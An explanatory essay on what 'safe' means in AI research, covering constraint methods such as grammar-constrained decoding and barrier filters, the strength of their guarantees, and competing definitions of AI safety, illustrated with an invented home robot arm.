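# What "safe" means in AI research, and what constraint methods can assure

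## Constraint methods and assurance claims

A constraint method is a technique that forces or steers an AI model's output to meet a stated condition, either while the model is producing the output or just afterwards. Programmers use these methods to make a language model write valid code, and roboticists use them to keep a robot's movements within limits. The specification is a precise statement of what the output must or must not be. The outputs that meet it form a mathematical region called the safe set, but they are not necessarily harmless.

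Researchers often call the constrained system safe, and some call it provably safe. Such a statement is an assurance claim when it is offered for other people to rely on. AI research has several competing definitions of safety, so "safe" may mean that the system satisfies a formula in one publication and that it rarely produces harmful text in another. To judge an assurance claim, a reader first needs to know what the method did to the model's output, which depends on how the model produces that output.

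### How a generative model produces its output

A large language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software selects one, appends it and runs the model again. In *SynCode* (2024), which describes a code-generation system, this loop ends when a special end token appears or the text meets another stopping rule. Each pass also produces hidden states, or activations, which are long lists of numbers in the model's intermediate layers that carry information about the prompt and the text so far. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat text generation as a sequence of decisions, in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and each new token is an action.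 This lets them draw on control theory and reinforcement learning, the training of decision-making programs by reward. Researchers in both fields have long worked on keeping systems that change over time within set limits.

Diffusion models, which mostly generate images, start from random noise the same size as the finished output and refine all of it at once over a fixed number of steps. The early steps settle the broad layout, and the later steps fill in the detail. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) used up to 200 steps to produce a picture of a bedroom. In another experiment, they used 100 steps to turn noise into a motion plan, a short sequence of positions (waypoints) that a simpler controller then moves a robot arm through.

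A constraint can therefore act on the choice of each token, on each refinement step, on the activations inside the model, or on the finished output.

In this invented example, a home robot arm fetches cups and hands things to people. A diffusion model generates its motion plans, and a constraint method keeps every plan at least 10 cm from any person the arm's sensors detect. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives this kind of rule, "distance at least equal to a safety margin", as a usual way to write down collision avoidance. The arm approaches a person 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and each approach counts as one run.

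### Six families of constraint method

Grammar-constrained decoding restricts which tokens a model can choose at each step. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, for instance as JSON, a common data format. Before each choice, a parser finds the tokens that "will provably lead to outputs not in the grammar" (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). The software sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. Finding these tokens used to slow generation down, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports doing it up to 700 times faster than earlier methods on complex programming languages. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), the time savings of existing systems depend on having the grammar in advance. The guarantee covers only syntax, so a prescription in valid JSON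 can still contain a lethal dose. *GrammarRL* (2026) also points out that, because each decision is local, the software can allow a token after which the model assigns very low probability to every valid continuation.

Projection replaces an output that breaks a rule with the nearest one that meets it. If waypoints must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand, projection moves a waypoint planned at 6 cm out to 10 cm. This can guarantee that the output meets the rule, but the correction may ignore everything else that made the output good. When Gadginmath and colleagues required the bottom third of a bedroom picture to be dark, projection at every step produced what looked like a strip of black tape across the image, while their own method produced dark furniture. This is one comparison, made by the developers of the competing method, but the black strip is what one would expect from a correction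 that ignores the rest of the picture.

The competing method was a barrier filter. A barrier function is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the robot arm, it could be the distance to the nearest detected person minus 10 cm. At each refinement step, the filter computes the smallest change that keeps the sample within a limit. The limit starts loose, because random noise almost never meets the specification, and tightens to the real limit at the last step. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this on a task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block into place, with a cap on how sharply the planned path could bend. Over 100 episodes, the unfiltered planner broke the cap an average of 14 times per episode, and the filtered planner never did. Both scored 0.92 on the task, but filtering increased the time to produce a plan from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The cap applied directly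 to the commands. To avoid collisions, the invented arm would also need a model of how commands change its position, which this experiment did not test.

Nobody can write a formula for the set of harmful replies, so some steering methods train a classifier to learn the boundary from examples. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran language models over questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe, recorded the activations at every token, and trained small networks to tell the two groups apart. When activations fall on the unsafe side during generation, the software shifts them back towards the safe side and generation continues. The labels apply to whole answers, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful answer enter the training data as unsafe. *Barrier Steering* reports large reductions in successful attacks across four model families, and says its guarantee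 holds only if the learned boundary captures the intended property.

Ji and colleagues' method generates text under a safety cost budget. A scoring function assigns a safety cost to each partial answer, and a tracker subtracts that cost from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the software adds a very large penalty to the continuation, so the search turns to other candidates. Ji and colleagues prove that a policy that solves this problem stays within budget with probability one. Their working program, which searches among a limited number of candidates, only approximates that solution. Its measured safety rate was 91.04% on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The 91.04% rate is compatible with the theorem, but a reader who saw only the words "almost surely safe" would not expect it.

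Output filters inspect what a model generates without changing how it generates it. Tran and colleagues distinguish keyword filters, which a paraphrase can defeat, from classifier models, which detect more but require running another model. Either kind can block an output without supplying a better one. In that case a chatbot refuses, but a robot arm whose plan is blocked while it is holding a cup of tea over someone's lap needs a fallback action, which also has to be checked.

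### Soft guidance and hard enforcement

Soft guidance only makes violations less likely. For example, nudging each refinement step of a diffusion model toward a higher score from a classifier or reward function increases the share of samples that meet the condition, but some can still violate it. Hard enforcement removes violating outputs from what the system can produce, as long as the method's assumptions hold. A grammar mask is a form of hard enforcement because it sets the probability of a banned token to exactly zero.

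*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes constraint enforcement as a continuum. Some filters in the middle enforce the rule strictly when a permitted action exists and otherwise accept a violation at a penalty. The review recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, although they require an accurate model of the system and lead to cautious behaviour. Hard enforcement also does not ensure that the boundary is in the right place. A system can enforce a learned boundary without exception and still let through every harmful output that the classifier mistakes for a safe one.

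### Three strengths of constraint

Let N be the number of violations in a run. For the robot arm, a violation is any waypoint closer than 10 cm to a detected person. A constraint on N can have one of three strengths, illustrated here using one year's 7,300 approaches.

| Strength | Condition | What it allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average within a budget | Average of N ≤ 0.01 | 73 violations on average |
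| Probability below a bound | Probability that N ≥ 1 is ≤ 0.01 | 73 approaches with a violation on average, and any number of violations in each |
| No violation in any run | N = 0 every time | None |

An average budget of 0.01 violations per run permits one violation in every hundred runs, which this arm completes in five days. The count, N, also ignores severity, so a gripper that passes 9 cm from a sleeve adds as much to N as one that hits a face. The constraint therefore permits one severe violation in every hundred runs.

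*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) puts average budgets in the weakest of its three levels of safety, where the system is only encouraged to satisfy its constraints. That ranking is right in general, but it depends on the size of the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the average number of violations, so an average of 0.01 implies a probability of at most 0.01. A probability of 0.01 doesn't imply an equally low average. If one plan in a hundred has ten bad waypoints and the rest have none, the average is 0.1. Once the budget reaches 1, the inequality no longer limits the probability.

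A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how a limit on average damage can allow much more damage in some episodes. Each time a program goes left, it earns one point and causes one unit of damage. Going right ends the episode. Under the rule "never more than 5 units", the best strategy causes exactly 5 units every time. If the rule is instead "5 units on average", the best strategy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. This averages 5 units per episode, but one episode in six causes no damage and about 16% cause 10 units or more.

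The wording of a probability bound also needs care. Brunke and colleagues define the bound for each moment in time, while Wachi and colleagues define it for the whole run. In a plan with 16 waypoints, a 1% chance of violation at each waypoint could add up to a 16% chance for the plan. Sometimes the probability is over the randomness of the learning process rather than over runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an average-cost constraint holds with high probability in this sense, and explicitly distinguishes that constraint from a guarantee about every run. Discounting, a common technique, makes later costs count for less. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can cause an average-cost constraint that would otherwise imply a probability bound to miss that bound by a small margin, unless the designer tightens the budget.

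"Almost surely" means with probability one, so the meaning of the guarantee depends on which event it describes. In the work of Ji and colleagues, that event is the total cost staying within the budget. This guarantees "no violation" only if any single violation would exceed the budget.

### The four parts of an assurance claim

The statement "the arm is safe" leaves out nearly everything another person would need to rely on it. A usable claim specifies a property, the operating conditions, how reliably the property holds, and the evidence. For the arm, the property might be that waypoints lie at least 10 cm from any detected person, and the operating conditions might be a lit kitchen, one adult and working sensors. The property might hold "in every plan" or "in at least 99 plans out of 100". The evidence might be a proof about the filter, a log of past plans, or both. If a toddler moves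 in, the claim no longer covers the household, even though no component has failed.

This division closely follows established practice in assurance. The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019) vocabulary standard for systems and software is built around claims about properties, supported by argument and evidence. The table of contents of the newer edition, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), has separate headings for property, for uncertainty and confidence, and for conditions. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. They reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Most of the claims were conditional and based on tests, and many of the cases did not state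 how independent, recent or complete the evidence had to be.

The four parts also help in reading published results, such as the "100% constraint satisfaction" that Gadginmath and colleagues report. In the robot experiment, the property is an average bend below a fixed threshold, and the conditions are one block-pushing task with one existing planner. The strength of the claim is that no sampled plan violates the constraint. The evidence is a theorem, with its assumptions, and 100 episodes. This is a respectable result about smooth motion, but it doesn't address people near the arm.

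### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted. For the arm, verification means checking that each planned waypoint lies at least 10 cm from every detected person, and a computer can do this for millions of plans. Validation requires someone to think about what could happen in a kitchen. Suppose that one waypoint lies 10 cm to the left of a person's wrist and the next lies 10 cm to the right. Both waypoints pass, but the straight path between them goes through the wrist. Or suppose that the sensors miss a child behind a chair. The plan still passes as the arm swings towards the child, because the rule covers only detected people. Checking more plans against the same rule would not reveal either fault.

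In preliminary trials, Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers as barrier functions to keep inappropriate content out of pictures. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images a high safety score, which satisfied the constraint, so the filter did not intervene. They conclude that their theorem guarantees membership of the specified set, but not that the set matches the intended meaning of safety. They advise practitioners to treat the method as a way to enforce a given constraint exactly, "not as a substitute for specifying what safety means".

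## Finding out what "safe" means in a claim

Validating a specification requires first finding out what people wanted from it. The word "safe" is little help, because AI researchers use it in at least five senses, each with its own test of success. The same behavior can pass one test and fail another.

### Five meanings in use

Safety engineers, who work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, generally call a system safe when the remaining risk of harm is low enough to accept. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) applies this idea to AI, defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The definition allows for some harm, since people can rarely avoid it altogether. It applies to a system in use, including its operators and surroundings, rather than to an algorithm alone. According to *Concept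 Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the same conception appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and in ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes a close variant from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards: "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

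To meet this test, a developer has to estimate the risk of a stated use and show that it is below a level somebody has agreed to accept. *AI and World Models* (2026) applies the test to a proposed "provably safe" system built around a language model, where "safe" means that the probability of harm multiplied by its severity stays below a certified level. Proving that would require figures for injuries and their causes, which aren't needed to prove that outputs satisfy a formula.

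*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses a much broader meaning, under which research belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". These harms include biased decisions, lost privacy and economic damage as well as human extinction. The natural test is whether people suffer less harm with the method than without it. A filter that cuts the burns a robot causes from ten a year to five would pass, although few people would call the robot safe. The definition describes a field of research and doesn't set a level of safety that a product must reach.

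Other researchers reserve the word for avoiding catastrophe or extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the separate term "existential safety" and explicitly sets aside many other safety and social issues. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had a somewhat lower threshold. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the bill's main targets as mass casualties and major financial damage. A clean record is weak evidence of safety in this sense, because a system could run for years without incident before a single catastrophic failure. Developers therefore tend to argue from what a model can do. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that such arguments often lack a numerical threshold, or even a definition of "catastrophe".

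For language models, "safe" often means that the model avoids a list of harmful outputs, such as hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) extends the list to 20 categories, some of which concern actions as well as text, and ranks 18 models on them. First place shows only that a model did better than the other 17. How safe a model looks also depends on the list. Nearly all the models did well in the groups of categories called Fundamental Safety and Industrial Safety but showed much higher risks in areas such as autonomous action and the control of physical machines, so a list without those areas would have made them look safer.

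People also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) asks whose definition of safety should take priority when people differ over which content is harmful. Even with an agreed list, the score may be a poor guide to safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

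In control theory and safe reinforcement learning, a system is safe while it stays inside a specified set. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) maps the vocabulary of safety papers and identifies a distinct cluster of this work. Researchers in this cluster study how to control agents under constraints, mostly in simulation, and concentrate on well-defined mathematical problems such as stability and constraint satisfaction. Checking whether a system is safe in this sense requires no information about injuries, and the set may concern something as harmless as the colour of an image. Learned constraints mix this meaning with the previous one, because their boundary is learned from answers that people labelled harmful or harmless.

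### Where safety ends and security begins

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. A safe system avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks. In their example, someone sending a message over a noisy line can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver notices random corruption. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so protection against attackers requires a code that depends on a secret key. Habli also uses intent to separate accidents from security events, but points out that surgeons intentionally harm patients, with good reason, when they make an incision.

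*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety work prevents a system from harming its surroundings, while security work prevents hostile people or conditions in those surroundings from harming the system. The two approaches usually agree, but they differ when a user tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software. Lin and colleagues treat this as a security failure because the user acted deliberately. By Khlaaf's definition, it is also a safety failure because the system harms its surroundings. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also counts malicious use as part of safety.

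A claim that a home robot arm is safe may cover accidents but not attacks. Suppose someone tampers with the arm's sensors so that it no longer detects people, and it hits someone. A supplier who tested the arm only in ordinary kitchens has no evidence about this case, and should state whether the claim includes attacks.

In February 2025, the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Axios article *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and data theft, but they disagree about safety. Some use "safety" to mean reliable operation, while others use it to cover deepfakes and biased decisions too.

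### The evidence that nobody has settled the definition

Fearnley and Habli find no clear consensus, in practice or in academia, on what makes an AI system safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report the same lack of consensus on what counts as safety research. Writers who are about to analyse or propose a definition have some reason to find fault with existing ones, so their reports are not quite independent evidence. People who have tried to count safety papers are better sources, because they needed a definition for another purpose.

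The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes statistics on AI research. Its staff found no authoritative definition of safety research, so they defined it as research that helps AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. They tested the definition by labelling articles with it, and revised it over several rounds. They then wrote simple labelling rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept each rule whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. The staff used these rules to label a larger collection of articles, and trained a classifier on that collection. ETO advises readers to treat the resulting totals as estimates.

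Those totals depend on the definition of safety, so two careful counts of "AI safety papers" could differ widely without either being wrong. ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. It also leaves out articles on how AI might eventually destabilise governments, because it counts only direct effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include both privacy and damage to democracy.

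Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh addressed the problem with a systematic literature review. They searched the Web of Science and Scopus databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts, they read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about one in seven of the total. They dropped papers that did not focus on AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain.

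Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers models that misread corrupted or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers on superintelligence and extinction. Roughly a tenth of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments, while algorithms tested in practice frequently lacked rigorous guarantees. They conclude that AI safety covers far more than extinction and continues older work on the safety of technology.

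The variety Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found is real, but the proportions partly reflect how they searched. Searching for the word "robust" favours papers about noisy data. Excluding online forums and most papers without peer review leaves out places where people discuss extinction at length, as they acknowledge for the forums. The search's closing date also excludes most research on current language models. Their review is good evidence that researchers use "safety" for many different problems, but much weaker evidence about which use is most common today.

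The disagreement extends to public policy. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treats discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 was mostly about mass casualties and large financial losses. Wang points out that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. For example, a hiring program that unfairly rejects women would fail the *Blueprint* but cause no mass casualties. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups share loosely but interpret in their own ways. The ambiguity persists partly because it lets people with different worries support the same policy, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a particular system.

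### How the word came to cover so much

Fearnley and Habli call the change "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept widens horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant children repeatedly and intentionally attacking others who had less power than they did. People later extended it horizontally to adults in workplaces and to messages online, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

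Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, which deals with harm to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health there mostly means physical injury or severe psychological damage. In discussions of AI, safety has expanded horizontally to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and the erosion of democracy, and to human extinction, and vertically to anxiety, loneliness and dependence on chatbots. In one study they cite, mental health worsened in more than 34% of the participants who talked regularly with character-based chatbots. Fearnley and Habli attribute the expansion mainly to the technology. Older control systems followed fixed rules inside one plant or vehicle, whereas a chatbot can hold personal conversations with millions of people.

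Another account puts concern about extinction first, the reverse of the order that Fearnley and Habli describe. According to Lin and colleagues, people who discussed AI safety in the mid-2000s were mainly concerned with protecting humanity from hypothetical machines of general or superhuman intelligence. Around 2015 the label began to cover nearer problems as well, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. As it became less specific, some researchers who cared mainly about extinction switched to the terms "AI alignment" or "existential safety".

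Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House blueprint, says that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams always defined "AI safety" broadly, and that the British government tried to narrow it (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their comparison is partly between safety in general and AI safety in particular. They support the comparison with statements from governments, institutes and researchers, but do not measure how often people used each meaning at different times. The statements show that "AI safety" now covers injustice, extinction and emotional wellbeing, but not that it spread to them from a single original meaning.

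Fearnley and Habli avoid calling the change progress or decline. A broad concept encourages developers to look for harms that older methods missed and to specify which harms they mean. It also causes disputes over priorities and can make the word useless for making decisions. They also cite the danger of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in safety.

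### Keep the engineering meaning, broaden it or use other words

Khlaaf wants AI researchers to return to the engineering meaning. She mainly objects that many of them equate safety with a system doing what people intended, which is roughly what they mean by alignment. An engineer would call the intended behaviour a system requirement and would write safety requirements separately. In her example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of other drivers to reach every turn does what its makers intended but is still dangerous. She argues that a complex system can cause unexpected harm even while it meets a well-meant specification.

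Khlaaf and Myers West add that buyers and regulators associate words such as "safety" and "safety case" with established standards, so a developer who uses these words without meeting the standards can mislead the people who approve a system. They are mainly concerned with military AI, and they draw their examples from the published frameworks of AI companies, including Google DeepMind. They also object to technologists deciding how much risk the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that deciding whether to accept it is a political matter.

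Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise a stronger version of the engineering view, in which research counts as AI safety only if it applies the methods of safety engineering. This would exclude philosophical work on whether capable AI agents would seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them, though both aim to reduce harm. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms that autonomous AI agents might cause. This is a sound objection to defining a research field by engineering methods, but it doesn't answer most of Khlaaf's case, which concerns what developers must establish before they call a system safe. A funder could support every kind of research that reduces harm and still refuse to call a product safe until somebody had shown that its risk was acceptable.

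The engineering meaning of "safe" can also cover harms other than physical injuries. Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model that produces biased text. She rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Habli wants AI safety to consider many kinds of harm, from social bias to physical accidents, while keeping the specialist methods that engineers have developed. People can therefore disagree about which harms to include and still agree that a claim of safety needs an acceptable level of risk.

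Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for their broad definition of the field. The definition captures what existing research has in common, and they expect it to reduce more harm than a narrower one would. Many harms share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data. Someone who studies only catastrophic risks could miss useful findings from research on hate speech. They also worry that a developer could use a narrow focus on future catastrophes to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and they want conferences to accept both kinds of work.

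To support the second reason, they imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first should do best, since it can choose any project the others can. But the comparison assumes that researchers can judge which projects will prevent the most harm. A real community has limited attention and expertise, so specialising might help it even if the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

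Albergotti makes a practical version of this objection. He notes that the American agency responsible for workplace safety does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thinks no single organisation could handle every effect of AI, and that combining them exposes work on biological weapons to political fights over the diversity of generated images. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition does exclude some work, such as research on whether those who hold power over AI hold it legitimately, and work whose only aim is to help people flourish. They also reply that research on catastrophes would keep its priority wherever it prevented the most harm. However, they suspect that it does not deserve greater priority than other work, which is the outcome that people worried about extinction fear.

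Those people often prefer separate names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, recommended that people name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, because it would separate research on catastrophes from related work on present harms. Their objection is about how researchers organise themselves, so it has little force against Aguirre's advice when the task is to describe one product. "This arm will not burn anyone" is easier to check than "this arm is safe", but it still leaves out where the arm operates and how certain anyone can be.

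### Six questions to put to a claim

A reader can work out what an individual claim means before researchers settle these disputes. Suppose the supplier of the home robot arm calls it safe because its filter enforces the 10 cm rule in every plan. The arm often carries hot tea. In this home, its sensors miss a person in one approach in 1,000, and one in ten of those misses ends in a minor burn.

1. Which harm does the claim concern? The supplier measured distance, which is not itself a harm. Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, from the risk that it will do so. Here an undetected person within the arm's reach is a hazard, and burns and bruises are possible harms. A leak of video from the arm's camera would be a different harm, on which the distance rule has no effect.

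2. Who could suffer it? The buyer chose to live with the arm, but a toddler or a visitor did not. Averages can also hide differences between people. If the sensors rarely miss adults but often miss toddlers, an overall rate of one in 1,000 understates the danger to the toddlers.

3. How severe would it be? If the claim gives only likelihood multiplied by severity, frequent bruises and a very rare death can produce the same number. People may not value them equally. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that Starr described one way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each.

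4. In which setting does the claim hold? Khlaaf recommends writing down an operational design domain, which is the name for operating conditions in work on self-driving cars. For an arm that carries hot tea, it might require lids on all the cups. General-purpose models have so many uses that Khlaaf considers their safety impossible to assess without such a description. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

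5. What level of risk is acceptable? Engineers use safety integrity levels to state how reliable a protective function must be. At the lowest level, it may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when somebody needs it. At the highest, the range is 0.001% to 0.01%. Two systems with rated safety functions can thus differ a thousandfold. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared with the ordinary risks of daily life. The household with the arm might accept one minor burn every ten years, or 0.1 a year. At 7,300 approaches a year, the arm can be expected to cause 0.73, about seven times the limit.

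6. Who decided that this level was acceptable? A supplier who sets the limit alone can choose one that the product already meets. Habli argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in the decision and hear about the benefits as well as the risks. If nobody has set a limit, the risk may be known but its acceptability is still open.

The answers lead to different verdicts on the same arm, depending on the meaning of "safe".

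| Meaning of "safe" | What is known about the arm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stays inside a specified set | Every planned waypoint is at least 10 cm from any detected person | Safe |
| Free from unacceptable risk | An estimated 0.73 minor burns a year, against a household limit of 0.1 | Unsafe |
| Prevents or reduces harm | Nobody has compared injuries with and without the filter | Unassessed |
| Avoids catastrophe | Nobody has studied what a faulty update sent to every arm at once could do | Unassessed |
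| Avoids listed harmful content | The available tests examine text, and the arm produces movements | Unassessed |

These burns happen to people the sensors miss, so better sensors would reduce them, but increasing the filter's distance from 10 cm to 20 cm would not. If the sensors missed a person in only one approach in 10,000, and a tenth of those approaches still ended in a burn, the expected number of burns would fall to 0.073 a year. That is within the household's limit, so the arm would become acceptably safe with regard to burns. It would count as "safe" with respect to the specified set both before and after the change.

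## Checking a guarantee when the constraint is a formula

The supplier's statement that every plan keeps 10 cm from any detected person rests on a guarantee, which is a proof that a property holds whenever certain assumptions hold. If the property is a formula, a computer can test any single output against it, and a patient reader can follow the proof. The barrier filter that Gadginmath and colleagues built is a good example because its central proof takes only a few lines. Checking whether the program behind the results meets the theorem's assumptions takes longer.

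### The narrowing tube

Let x be the output that a diffusion model is refining and h be the barrier function. The safe set contains every x with h(x) ≥ 0. The steps count down from K to 0, so x(K) is random noise and x(0) is the finished output.

Under the arm's 10 cm rule, a waypoint that starts 2 cm from a person has h = 2 − 10 = −8. The filter adds an allowance, r(k), which covers the shortfall at the start, never grows and reaches zero at the last step. This avoids a large jump to 10 cm before any of the plan is settled. If the allowance shrinks steadily from 8 to 0, the waypoint must be at least 2 cm from the person at the start of sampling, 6 cm halfway through and 10 cm at the end. Gadginmath and colleagues call the permitted region a safety tube because it narrows onto the safe set during sampling.

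Write m(k) = h(x(k)) + r(k) for the margin inside the tube. The filter has to keep

m(k − 1) ≥ (1 − c) × m(k)

at every step, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. In words, a positive margin may shrink by at most the fraction c per step. Theorem 4.2 states that if this condition holds at every step, the finished output lies in the safe set. The proof is by induction. The allowance makes m(K) zero or positive. Whenever m(k) is zero or positive, so is (1 − c) × m(k), and therefore so is m(k − 1). Repeating this down to the last step gives m(0) ≥ 0. The allowance is then zero, so m(0) is simply h(x(0)), which must also be zero or positive.

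The argument does not depend on the neural network or on the shape of the safe set, so the theorem is very general. For the same reason, it does not show how the program can meet the condition at every step, which is the hard part.

To do so, the software first draws the random noise for the step and then computes the smallest correction that meets the condition given that noise. If the model's own step already meets the condition, the correction is zero. Otherwise the filter pushes x in the direction in which h rises fastest, just far enough to meet it. The argument relies on this order, which is possible because the noise is simulated. A real arm's controller can't measure a knock from a passing child before it happens, so this part of the argument doesn't carry over to disturbances in a kitchen.

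A second theorem limits how far the filter can shift the model's outputs from what the model would have produced alone. Each correction adds to the limit in proportion to its squared size divided by the squared noise level, so the same correction counts four times as much once the noise has halved. Early corrections therefore add less, and the tube encourages them. In one test, Gadginmath and colleagues used the filter to place a window in a bedroom picture, then switched the filter off before sampling finished. The window looked the same when the filter was off for the last 5% of sampling. When it was off for the last 30%, the thin bars across the glass disappeared, and when it was off for the last 90%, there was no window.

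### What the program computes instead

The condition involves the value of h at the next position, which depends on the correction in a complicated way, so for most barrier functions no simple formula gives the smallest correction exactly. The program therefore replaces h with its tangent, a straight-line approximation at the current position. The correction is then easy to compute, but it meets the original condition only approximately.

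The error shrinks with smaller steps and a less curved h. Gadginmath and colleagues say that small built-in margins absorb it in practice. They acknowledge that they have no uniform bound on the violation that could build up over a whole run, because it depends on the trained network. They still label the output a "safe sample" in the algorithm's description.

In the window experiment, they measured how far the actual barrier value was from the tangent's prediction. In the worst step, the difference was between 5.81 and 22.69, depending on the schedule for shrinking the allowance. The tolerance for each finished pixel was 0.005, more than a thousand times smaller. This comparison is less alarming if the worst errors came early, when the allowance was also large, but the published figures do not show at which step they occurred.

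Each pixel's barrier is a tolerance minus a squared colour distance. This function curves downwards, so its tangent always lies above it. With a steadily shrinking allowance, the true margin is therefore never better than predicted, and errors at different steps cannot cancel out. Once the margin falls below zero, the induction no longer applies, because the condition then requires only that the next value be slightly less negative. With the published settings and 200 steps, that recovers 0.25% of a shortfall per step, or about 39% over a run. Every finished image reportedly still met the constraint. This is evidence that the program works on these tasks, but the theorem does not explain the success of any run in which the margin fell below zero.

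Gadginmath and colleagues recommend a schedule that shrinks the allowance fastest at the start, since it had the smallest error. They attribute the largest error to a "back-loaded" schedule that leaves most of the shrinking until late. Their formulas don't support this explanation, because both schedules do most of their shrinking early. Halfway through sampling, 18% of the allowance remains under the recommended schedule and 12.5% under the "back-loaded" one. The four schedules' worst errors, ordered from most to least allowance left at the halfway point, were 7.42, 10.04, 5.81 and 22.69, which show no clear trend. Each figure comes from a single starting noise.

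An experiment that accepted images that matched either of two windows has a smaller gap. The true barrier is the larger of two values, which has a sharp corner where they are equal, so the program uses a smooth substitute. The substitute is always slightly larger than the true value, so an image that narrowly fails to match either window could still pass. The two windows were different enough that this made little practical difference.

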